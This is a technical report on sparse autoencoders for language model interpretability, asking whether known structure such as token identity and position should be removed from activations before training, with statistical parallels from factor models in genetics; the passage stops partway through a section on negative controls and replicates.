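# Should sparse decompositions of neural network activations remove known structure first?

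## Background: what a sparse autoencoder learns and what is known beforehand

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. During training, the SAE receives millions or billions of vectors of these internal states, without labels, and searches for a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them.

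But the researcher who collects those vectors knows, for each one, which piece of text the model was reading, where that piece was and what came before it. Part of each vector may be predictable from these facts alone. The researcher can remove that part before training the SAE, or leave it in for the SAE to represent along with everything else. The better choice depends on where the vectors come from and what the SAE is for.

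### From tokens to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, fragments generally longer than a character and shorter than a word. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (Krishnamurthy 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). The model learns one vector for each token, called its embedding, so every occurrence of the same token enters the network as the same list of numbers (4,096 numbers in Llama 3, an open model from Meta). A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the model uses the final vector at each position in the text to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

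The token embedding carries no information about order. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that SAE researchers still use often, learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. Many later models instead use rotary position embeddings, which act inside attention, the operation by which a layer gathers information from earlier tokens. Attention compares a "query" vector at one token with "key" vectors at others. As *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) describes the rotary method, the model rotates each pair of coordinates in the query and key at position p by an angle pω, where ω is that pair's frequency. The comparison then depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens, and the model adds no position vector to the token's embedding. GPT-J, an open model of this type, never adds the rotary embeddings to the running vector, according to *Representation of syntax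 in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026).

Position can still affect the activations of a rotary model. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that this masking alone makes attention depend implicitly on position. A researcher can read GPT-2's position vectors directly from its weights, but has to look for the effect of position in a rotary model's activations.

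Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward network that treats every token separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector, the residual stream, from which every layer reads by a linear map and to which it adds its result. For one token at one layer this gives:

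activation = token embedding (+ position vector, in GPT-2) + outputs of all layers so far

We can expect part of an activation to be predictable because the current token's embedding is still a term in this sum twenty layers up. Elhage and colleagues add that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The architecture therefore does not determine how much of the embedding survives at a given depth, so it has to be measured.

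An activation depends only on the current token and the text before it, and the network's computation is deterministic, so anyone who has that text can predict the activation perfectly by running the model. To be useful, the word "known" must therefore mean something narrower than predictable. In this report it means predictable by a rule so simple that the researcher counts the result as already understood, such as one average vector per token. The researcher has to decide how simple the rule must be.

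### The dictionary and its budget

The individual coordinates of a network's internal vectors tend to be poor units of analysis. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, which works as long as few properties are present at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) turned this into an estimation problem by assuming that every activation is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large unknown set and trying to recover that set.

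An SAE does so with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x they compute

z = σ(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = b + Dz

Here E is a matrix with one row for each hidden unit, σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and z is the resulting sparse code. The columns of D are the learned directions, which form the dictionary, and a and b are learned bias vectors. A hidden unit together with its column of D is called a latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this term to distinguish what an SAE has learned from a feature, which is a property that the model itself represents. A latent may match a feature well. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

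Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on z)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. In early SAEs, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the entries of z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty also pushes every active latent's value towards zero. Their TopK version keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. McDougall and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold for each latent, and they penalise the number of active latents, known as L0. Both versions have a sparsity budget, which is fixed at k for TopK and held near some average L0 for JumpReLU.

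These budgets are small. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for its own models. The ones for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers, and allow 50 or 100 latents to be active on any token. Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models, offers widths from 16,000 to a million latents and budgets from 10 to 150 active latents. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for one of these sets, suggests 64,000 or 256,000 latents with 30 to 60 active for most tasks.

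A budget of that size limits what the SAE can represent. Under TopK, a slot used for one property is unavailable for another. Under a penalty on L0, activating a latent on a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error there by more than λ. Since training averages the error over all tokens, the total value of a latent is roughly the number of times it fires multiplied by the error it removes each time. Training therefore favors patterns that are both frequent and large, such as common tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found latents that respond only to apostrophes, to full stops, to the token "the" or to line breaks. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that between 35% and 45% of the latents in one public SAE for GPT-2 reconstruct common single tokens. Their remedy is a lookup table that adds a stored vector for each token to the reconstruction. The percentage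 comes from a medium-sized SAE on a small model and may not generalize far. The same paper shows that narrow SAEs have no room for individual tokens, and that latents become more token-specific as the dictionary grows.

Increasing the number of latents or k makes the choice less severe but doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls smoothly as either increases, and that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at a fixed k. But as k approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents fire on a large share of tokens, which defeats the purpose of a sparse decomposition.

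### Two measures of reconstruction

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that does no better than the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues report its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained. Dooms and Wilhelm instead divide the length of the error by the length of the activation. Their measure can differ greatly from explained variance. If all activations share a large constant offset, an SAE that returns only the offset scores well on Dooms and Wilhelm's measure but has an explained variance of zero.

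Added cross-entropy measures how much the reconstruction error worsens the model's next-token predictions. The researcher replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, runs the remaining layers and records the increase in loss. McDougall and colleagues report the increase itself, while Dooms and Wilhelm divide it by the original loss, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is 0.3 on the first scale and 0.1 on the second. Some researchers instead report the share of the loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

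Explained variance and added cross-entropy do not always change together. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with budgets of 80 and 160 active latents. The larger budget hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original. So a small share of the variance can have a considerable effect on next-token prediction. A known component could therefore account for most of the variance but much less of what the later layers use.

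### The known component

Write c for the known variables of an activation (its token, say, or its position) and m(c) for the vector that some fixed rule assigns to them. Then

activation = known component + dictionary × sparse code + error

x = m(c) + Dz + e

The remainder is x − m(c). Conditioning on c means accounting for m(c) when learning the dictionary D. A researcher can subtract m(c) first and train the SAE on the remainder, or fit m and D together in one model. Estimating m well is a separate statistical problem.

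The ordinary SAE already has this form, with m(c) = b for every token. Bricken and colleagues note that because the same bias appears at the input and the output, their SAE in effect subtracts one fixed vector from all activations and then decomposes what is left. They initialized that vector at the geometric median of the data, a robust kind of average. On toy problems with an offset, they did not get the expected behaviour until they added this bias. McDougall and colleagues also subtract b during training and afterwards fold it into the encoder. This leaves the encoder's output unchanged because E(x − b) + a equals Ex + (a − Eb). *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns an image model, instead subtracts the training mean beforehand, so that the latents describe variation around the average.

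A learned b tends to settle near the mean minus the latents' average contribution, which is nonzero because the entries of z are never negative. It still plays the same role as the mean, so standard SAE training already accounts for what all activations have in common. The open question is how far to go beyond a single average, perhaps to one average per token or to a prediction from an earlier layer.

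Some standard practice already removes a little more known structure, though it isn't described that way. The Qwen team discarded activation vectors of extreme length before training, and in two of its models these came most often from the first token of a sequence. This handles an effect of position by removing the affected data.

When m(c) is richer than a constant, explained variance is harder to interpret because part of it comes from m(c). Suppose the known component accounts for 60% of the variance and the SAE recovers half of the remainder. The full reconstruction then explains 80%, but the SAE contributes only 20 points of that. An ordinary SAE that also reaches 80% explains all of it with its latents.

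### Cheaper reconstruction or a better list

Conditioning can serve two aims, one of which is to use the sparsity budget more efficiently. The vector m(c) has to be stored but doesn't count toward the budget, so the same k should give a more accurate reconstruction, or fewer latents should give the same accuracy. Measuring explained variance and added cross-entropy at a fixed budget tests this fairly directly.

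The other aim is a more useful list of features, with fewer that identify the input token and more that show what the model has computed from it. No comparable test exists for this aim. McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. Good reconstruction is a weak guide. In the limiting case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 can place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct everything perfectly while containing no structure.

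Automated interpretability scores favour latents that fire on a single token, because these are easy to describe. In the usual test, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict where the latent will fire. Bricken and colleagues ran this test on an SAE for a transformer with randomised weights, which had learned nothing about language. That SAE's latents had a higher median score than those of the trained model, and more of them fired on a single token. Removing token identity could therefore lower an SAE's interpretability score while making its list of latents more informative.

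The aims can also conflict over what to leave out of the list. When Cunningham and colleagues suppressed an apostrophe latent, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as expected if the model uses the apostrophe to predict possessives and contractions. A stored average vector for the apostrophe would make reconstruction easier, but it could also replace a latent that explains a prediction. It could not replace every apparent apostrophe latent, because the same dictionary had others for particular contexts, such as the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", which an average over all apostrophes cannot distinguish.

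The Qwen team traced stray Chinese text in an English answer to a strongly active Chinese-language latent, and suppressing that latent removed the problem. The language of a document is easy to record in advance, so a researcher could treat it as a known variable and subtract the average activation for each language. The autoencoder would then probably need fewer active latents to reconstruct the activations, but the Chinese-language latent might never form. The Chinese-language direction would still exist as the difference between two of the subtracted averages, but a researcher would have to inspect m(c) to find it.

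## Measuring how much the known variables explain

A researcher can estimate the known component before training any SAE. The simplest method is to collect activations from one layer, group them by a known variable such as the current token, and average each group. These averages serve as m(c), and the variable's share of the variance is

known share = 1 − Σ‖x − m(c)‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

This share is explained variance computed with m(c) in place of the SAE's reconstruction. When the known variable is a vector, such as the activation at an earlier layer, a regression replaces the group averages. The closer the share is to zero, the less conditioning can help.

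### Dividing the variance between token and position

Suppose an activation is a single number. Token A has the value 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 2, while token B has 1 and 3. The overall average is 4.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 35.

The token averages are 7 and 2, each 2.5 away from the overall average. Over four observations, token therefore explains 4 × 6.25 = 25 of the total squared deviation. The position averages are 3 and 6, so position explains 4 × 2.25 = 9. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction between token and position, because moving from position 1 to position 2 adds 4 to token A but only 2 to token B, and no sum of a token effect and a position effect can reproduce that difference. For real activations, the researcher does the same for every coordinate and adds up the results.

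The three parts add up to 35 only because each token occurs equally often at each position. In an unbalanced version of this example, the values are the same, but A occurs once at position 1 and three times at position 2, and B occurs three times at position 1 and once at position 2.

| | Token and position unrelated | Token and position correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Total sum of squares | 35 | 99.5 |
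| Token alone | 25 (71%) | 84.5 (85%) |
| Position alone | 9 (26%) | 60.5 (61%) |
| Token, after position | 25 (71%) | 37.5 (38%) |
| Position, after token | 9 (26%) | 13.5 (14%) |
| Interaction | 1 (3%) | 1.5 (2%) |

In the second case the separate shares of token and position add up to 146%. Token A mostly occurs at position 2, where values are higher, so its average includes some of the effect of position. With these data, about 47% of the variance could be attributed to either variable. A researcher who plans to remove both needs only their joint share, but removing only the token will probably remove much of the position effect too.

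Real text has such correlations. If every sequence starts at the beginning of a document, words typical of titles are more common at early positions. Cutting documents at arbitrary points removes most of this correlation between token and position, but no similar step removes the one between token and topic, because recipes contain "oven" more often than contracts do.

Small groups cause a different error. If a token occurs only once in the sample, its activation equals the average for that token, so the average appears to explain it perfectly. Even if token identity had no effect, averages over ten occurrences per token would seem to explain about 10% of the variance. Computing the averages on one half of the data and the share of variance explained on the other half removes this bias, and if anything gives a share that is slightly too low.

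### Position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied this kind of analysis to every layer of several language models. They split each activation into four parts:

activation = global mean + position mean + context mean + remainder

A "context" here is one whole sequence of text. The position mean is the average over all sequences at one position, and the context mean is the average over all positions in one sequence, each minus the global mean. Every sequence has exactly one token at every position, so the shares of position and context don't overlap and can be added. This split has no separate term for token identity, and Song and Zhong note that the remainder contains token-specific information.

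In GPT-2, on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText, the position means have an estimated rank of about 11, averaged over layers, so the effect of position occupies roughly 11 of the 768 dimensions. Song and Zhong also report a "relative norm" for the position means, which averages 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, a model with rotary embeddings.

The relative norm is a ratio of two operator norms, each of which measures how far a set of vectors extends along its single strongest direction, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that position explains 84% of the variance. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 10, all due to position, and 90 other directions have a variance of 1 each, none of it due to position. The relative norm is then close to 1, although position explains only 10% of the variance. The relative norm is also 1.000 at GPT-2's input layer, where each activation is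 the sum of a position vector and a token embedding. Position can't explain all the variance there, because different tokens have different embeddings.

The measure is still useful for comparing layers and corpora. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, it stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then drops to 0.63 at layer 10 and 0.08 at layer 12. On GitHub code, it has already fallen to 0.49 by layer 8. An average over layers or a figure from another corpus is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the activations the SAE will decompose.

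Song and Zhong also found that position means and context means are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05, so subtracting one should leave the other mostly intact. The two overlap more in Llama 2, where the similarity is 0.19.

They left the first token of each sequence out of these measurements because it attracts disproportionate attention. Extreme activations are another reason to leave it out. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* describes how a few tokens develop huge values in a few coordinates, which produce nearly constant vectors. Suppose that the first of 512 tokens has an activation of length 100 and the others have length 1. Its squared length is 10,000, against a total of 511 for the rest, so a variable that only marks the first position would explain about 95% of the variance without distinguishing the other 511 tokens from one another.

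### The share that belongs to the token

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly measuring how much token identity explains. They studied six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters, three of them from the open Pythia family. For 78 English words that can be either a noun or a verb, such as "walk", they averaged the activations of each word in each role. They then split these averages, as in the example above, into effects of the word, its grammatical class and the interaction between the two. A second test used 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. To keep sampling noise from inflating the shares, they estimated every component separately on two halves of the data and counted only what the two estimates had in common.

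The word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between tokens, the class for 1% to 3% and the interaction for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% depended on the particular context. The word is by far the largest known component, but removing it leaves most of the variation.

These figures don't transfer directly to an SAE's training data. The sample contains no punctuation and few function words, which make up much of ordinary text. Houghton and colleagues also divided every coordinate by its standard deviation to keep a few coordinates with very large values from dominating. This suits their linguistic question, but the loss of an SAE trained on unscaled activations measures errors in the original units. A share used to decide about conditioning should be computed with the same scaling as the SAE's loss.

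Near the output, the next token also explains some of the variance. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups late activations by the next token instead of the current one. Broad categories of next token explain 4.3% to 12% of the variance in most of the models (28% in GPT-2 XL), and the identity of the token within its category explains another 4% to 13%. The paper also gives a practical reason to report shares of variance: they have no units, so they can be compared across models of different widths. In an earlier version of the work, a metric with units had produced a false scaling trend of two orders of magnitude.

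### Cosine similarity and the common mean

Other evidence about tokens comes from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm took the last activation from each of 38,000 prompts and compared it with isolated-token vectors, the activations that tokens produce when they follow only the beginning-of-sequence marker. The last activation was highly similar to the vector for the prompt's own last token at every layer they tested, including the late layers of Gemma 2B.

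Two activations can have a high cosine without sharing any token information, because activations tend to lie far from the origin in a common direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2's early and middle layers, a token's average vector lies about 0.8 times as far from the common mean as the common mean lies from the origin. The ratio falls to 0.3 at the last layer. If two vectors share a mean of length 1 and each departs from it by r, in directions perpendicular to the mean and to each other, their cosine is 1/(1 + r²). That gives 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3.

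Measurements agree with this rough calculation. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the representations of randomly chosen words in GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between cluster centers of activations in a small Pythia model, which drops to 0.002 after subtracting the mean. The problem is worse for vectors that are averages, such as context means. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that averaging over more tokens shrinks their individual differences but not the mean they share, so cosine similarity rises with the length of the text.

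Dooms and Wilhelm do not mention subtracting the mean, so their cosines probably overstate how much of an activation the token determines. Their ranking test is more convincing, since a common mean raises the similarity to all candidates. In a longer account of the work, they report that the correct token's vector was the closest in the whole vocabulary more than 20% of the time at every layer of every model tested. Guessing would succeed about once in 50,000 tries, or once in 256,000 for Gemma 2B. In GPT-2 the rate was 77% at layer 5 and 35% at layer 10, rising to 98% and 88% with vectors they trained together with an SAE.

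Token identity is therefore easy to recover deep in the network, but this doesn't measure its share of the variance either, because a small component can identify a token reliably. It also doesn't measure how much the later layers depend on the token. Dooms and Wilhelm say that an approximation from the last few tokens does not give similar next-token predictions.

The common mean also explains why two published estimates seem to conflict. Ethayarajh concluded that a fixed vector per word explains less than 5% of the variance in that word's activations, far below the 19% to 38% of Houghton and colleagues. Without first subtracting the mean, he calculated how much of a word's activations lay along their single strongest direction, and then subtracted the same figure for random words. Suppose that the common mean has a squared length of 9, the word's own component 0.3 and the context-specific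 part 0.7, all in perpendicular directions. The word then explains 30% of the variance around the mean. Ethayarajh's method would give about 93% for the word and 90% for random words, a difference of only 3%. Houghton and colleagues' figures are the relevant ones for an SAE that already subtracts a fixed vector.

### What ordinary SAEs spend on tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the large number of token latents to an imbalance in the training data. They counted short token sequences in OpenWebText and found about 2,000 that can appear more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one, and these dominate the training loss. The public GPT-2 SAE they examined reconstructed a token's isolated-token vector with less error and fewer latents the more often that token appeared in the corpus.

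To find out which latents were involved, they fed each vocabulary token to the model on its own and recorded which latents responded. At layer 8, 76% of latents responded to at least one isolated token. Their narrower estimate is that 35% to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. When they inspected the 24% that did not respond to any single token, they found more interesting semantic behavior.

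It is less certain how far this extends to other SAEs. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million latents from five models. It uses a stricter definition, under which a latent must respond to one vocabulary item and its variants. Such latents are concentrated in layer 0 and become much rarer with scale. Large SAEs in later layers may therefore have few latents for exactly one token but many for small groups of tokens or short phrases.

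Recent work on larger models supports that broader version of the complaint. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) write that many SAE latents are "boring" because they track syntax or specific tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. It compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, keeping the training text, the number of latents (65,536) and the average budget (128) the same.

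They randomly sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and checked whether at least six of ten passages that strongly activated each latent shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In the ordinary SAE, 17.2% of latents passed, compared with 34.8% in the chunk-level SAE. A latent with no clear pattern also fails the test, so the other 83% of the ordinary SAE's latents are not all token detectors.

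In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues separated words from meaning more sharply. They looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another, and rewrote the test passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The chunk-level latent still detected 66% of the passages. The latents of two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%, although one of those SAEs had the best average recall for reasoning patterns in the original wording.

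Averaging helps because features of a whole passage persist from token to token while lexical details tend to cancel out, but the lost details can matter. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), Der and colleagues trained SAEs on the average activation over one turn of a conversation. In one example, an assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's active latents were for digits and arithmetic. A language model judge chose the turn-averaged description of a turn over the ordinary one in about 80% of comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the ordinary latents and 73.9% with the turn-averaged ones.

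Der and colleagues also tried subtracting the turn's average and training a second SAE on the remainder, which conditions on the turn as the known variable. With 64 active latents for the average and 64 for the remainder, the relative squared error was 0.212, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE with 128. Representing the average took up half of the active latents. A token's average can be stored once and reused at every occurrence, but each new turn has its own average.

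### Do token latents reflect the model?

A defender of ordinary SAEs could say that these latents are boring but correct, because the model represents the current token and a faithful dictionary should too. Later layers do use this information. Song and Zhong examined induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. They separated the contribution of position from everything else and found that the non-positional part accounted for the attention to identical tokens, so an account of such a head that left out token identity would be wrong.

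This doesn't mean that 40% of a dictionary should consist of token latents, because that share depends on how often each token occurs in the SAE's training text. Bricken and colleagues also found similar latents in a model with randomised weights, which had learned nothing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explain about the same fraction of variance in an untrained 70-million-parameter Pythia model as in the trained one. If the untrained activations were Gaussian noise, the SAE could have explained only about 6% of the variance. The extra regularity probably comes from the input, since even an untrained model gives each token a fixed embedding. A large set of token latents is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in training, even where the model does use token identity.

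Some apparent token latents may also carry more than the token's identity. The interaction that Houghton and colleagues measured is almost absent at the input layer and grows with depth. In the largest Pythia model, after they removed both the word's average and the general noun-verb direction, a simple classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy (chance is 50%). One average vector for "walk" cannot represent that difference, but a latent that fires more strongly on the verb can. A researcher can check for this by comparing a latent's activation across many occurrences of its token. A stored average could replace the latent with little loss if the activation is nearly constant, but it would miss information if the activation changes with context.

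## Subtracting known variables: the statistical model

Whether a stored average can stand in for a latent depends on how the known and hidden parts of an activation are related. Statisticians worked on this problem in other fields first. A geneticist, for example, may measure thousands of genes in each tissue sample, know which laboratory processed the sample, and look for biological patterns that the laboratory doesn't explain. The usual tool is a factor model, which explains many measurements by a smaller set of unobserved variables, or factors. With known variables added, it becomes

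Y = XB + ZL + E

Each row of Y is one observation, such as a tissue sample or an activation. X holds the known variables and B their effects on the measurements. Z holds the value of every hidden factor for every observation, each row of L is the direction in which one factor moves the measurements, and E is noise. (X here stands for the known variables, whereas x stood for an activation in the earlier equations.)

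For token identity, X has one column per vocabulary token, with a 1 in the current token's column and 0 everywhere else. Each row of B is then the stored vector for one token, and XB is the known component m(c). If Z holds the sparse codes and L the dictionary, the model is the earlier decomposition x = m(c) + Dz + e, written for all activations at once.

### Regress, then factor the residuals

Hidden factors are often correlated with known variables. To allow for this, write Z = XA + W, where A describes how the average value of each factor depends on the known variables, and W is the variation in the factors that is unrelated to them. Substituting this into the model gives

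Y = X(B + AL) + WL + E

This equation leads to a two-step procedure. The researcher first regresses Y on X, which for token identity means averaging the activations of each token. The researcher then subtracts these predictions from Y and fits a factor model to the residuals, WL + E. Since L appears there unchanged, the residuals still contain the directions of the hidden factors, even if the factors are correlated with the known variables.

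The regression recovers B + AL rather than B, where B is the effect of the known variable and AL is the average contribution of the hidden factors that tend to accompany it. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) shows this by rotating the observations so that a single known variable is nonzero only in the first row. That row alone provides the estimate of B + AL, and the other rows contain only hidden factors and noise.

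Geneticists usually care about B, such as the effect of a disease on each gene, so they need a third step to separate B from AL. Gerard and Stephens (2017) show in *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* that this step has no unique solution without a further assumption. With p genes, q hidden factors and one known variable, the regression gives p numbers, but the researcher has to find p direct effects and q values of A.

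### Hidden factors that are uncorrelated with the known variables

*Restricted maximum-likelihood method for learning latent variance components in gene expression data* (Malik and Michoel, 2020) shows that requiring the hidden factors to be uncorrelated with the known variables does not worsen the fit, which supports using two steps instead of fitting everything at once. The paper models the effects of the known and hidden variables on each gene as random draws from a normal distribution. It splits every hidden factor into a linear combination of the known variables and a part uncorrelated with all of them. The linear combination can move into the known term, where it only changes the variances and covariances of the effects.

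They then split the data as well. Let y₁ be the part of a gene's measurements that lies in the space spanned by the known variables, and y₂ the rest. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the model, becomes

log p(y₁, y₂) = log p(y₂) + log p(y₁ | y₂)

y₂ no longer contains the known variables, so the first term is the likelihood of probabilistic PCA, a version of principal component analysis with an explicit noise term. The best hidden factors for this term are the leading principal components of the reduced data. Once these are fixed, the second term gives the remaining parameters by a formula. This method, which Malik and Michoel call LVREML, doesn't always maximize the total likelihood, but no other choice of the same number of hidden factors leaves less variance unexplained. Regressing first is therefore as good as fitting everything jointly if only squared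 error matters.

LVREML was tested on the activity of 5,720 genes in 1,012 yeast samples, with the main patterns of genetic variation as known variables. An older program, PANAMA, which searches for all the parameters numerically, reached the same likelihood, but its hidden factors had cosine similarities of up to 0.3 with the known variables. A biologist who read those factors as new discoveries would partly have rediscovered the genetic differences.

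In a second test, the known variables were the leading principal components of the gene activity itself. LVREML found the next components, whereas PANAMA mostly returned the ones it had been given. Joint fitting therefore doesn't by itself prevent the hidden variables from duplicating the known ones. An SAE trained jointly with a lookup table could have the same problem, unless its sparsity penalty is strong enough to prevent the duplication.

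### The overlap between known and hidden

Malik and Michoel acknowledge that their method can't establish whether the true hidden factors are uncorrelated with the known variables. The reason is an identity that holds for any matrix C of the right size:

XB + ZL = X(B + CL) + (Z − XC)L

The right-hand side adds CL to the effects of the known variables and subtracts XC from the hidden factors. Both sides predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

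*Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model* (Ouyang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies this ambiguity in school tests. Suppose one group of students scores lower on every question. The students may have less of the hidden ability that the test measures, or every question may be biased against them, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

For a language model, suppose that a feature for cooking text adds a vector v to the activation, and that 80% of the occurrences of "oven" are in cooking text. The stored vector for "oven" can then include none of v, all of it or anything in between, as long as the code makes up the difference:

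| Amount of v in the stored vector | Code in cooking text | Code elsewhere | Occurrences with a nonzero code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.8 (the average) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 20% |

All three rows reconstruct every activation equally well. Subtracting token averages means choosing the middle row. Statisticians usually make the same choice. For example, *Estimating and accounting for unobserved covariates in high dimensional correlated data* (2018) measures the strength of hidden factors using only the variation that can be distinguished with certainty from variation due to X.

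The ambiguity is greater for SAEs than for ordinary factor models. With ten factors and 5,000 genes, CL can only change B within a ten-dimensional space. An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its directions normally span the whole space. C can then be chosen to make B + CL equal to zero, which moves the entire known component into the code. An ordinary SAE does this when it represents tokens with latents. An SAE with a known component and one without it therefore fit the data equally well, and any preference between them has to come from the constraints on the code.

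### Does sparsity settle the question?

It can in the school test, where Ouyang and colleagues assume that most questions are unbiased and choose the version of B whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. If there is one ability and all questions measure it equally well, the solution is unique if slightly more than half of the questions are unbiased. Fewer are enough if the others are biased in both directions. Their algorithm first finds any solution that fits, alternating between the hidden abilities and the other parameters, and then chooses C.

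This assumption about B has no natural counterpart for activations. A token's embedding generally affects every coordinate of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect most entries of its stored vector to be zero.

SAEs are instead based on the assumption that Z is sparse, which does distinguish between the rows of the table. A penalty on the absolute values of the code averages 0.8 per occurrence of "oven" in the first row, 0.32 in the second and 0.2 in the third, so it is lowest when all of v is stored with the token. If only 10% of the occurrences of "water" are in cooking text, the penalty is lowest when none of v is stored with that token. In general, a feature goes into a token's stored vector if it accompanies more than half of the token's occurrences, and otherwise stays in the code.

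But SAE codes can't be negative, so the third row also requires a latent that points along −v and is active when "oven" appears outside cooking text. Without that latent, only the first row reconstructs everything exactly.

Sparsity can thus give a definite answer, but one that depends on how often words and topics occur together in the text used to train the decomposition. If the researcher replaced the recipes with repair manuals, "oven" might lose the cooking component from its stored vector, even though the language model was unchanged. The penalty selects the sparsest description, which need not match how the network computed the activation.

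The table also shows why Malik and Michoel's result doesn't carry over to a sparsity budget. The average minimizes the squared error of the prediction, but its row is the only one in which the code is nonzero on every occurrence. An SAE would probably leave the small leftover of 0.2v out of its code, but leaving out −0.8v would cause a much larger error. Fitting the stored vectors and the SAE jointly could avoid this problem, because the stored vector for "oven" would no longer have to equal the average.

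### Negative controls and replicates

Geneticists often resolve the ambiguity with additional measurements. *Correcting gene expression data* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed, 2012) uses two kinds. Negative-control genes are genes that the biology of interest should not affect, so patterns shared among them must come from unwanted sources such as the laboratory. Replicates are repeated measurements of the same tissue under different conditions. Since the biology is the same each time, any difference between them is unwanted variation.

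They tested these methods on three datasets in which the samples' true groups were known, but did not use those groups in the correction. After each correction, they clustered the samples and measured how far the clusters were from the true groups.

The second dataset, the most informative here, contains 147 brain tumors of three subtypes, each measured on three platforms. One version of the test included all tumors on all platforms. The other included only one subtype per platform, except for five replicate tumors that appeared on all three. The clustering error ranges from 0, for perfect clusters, to 2.

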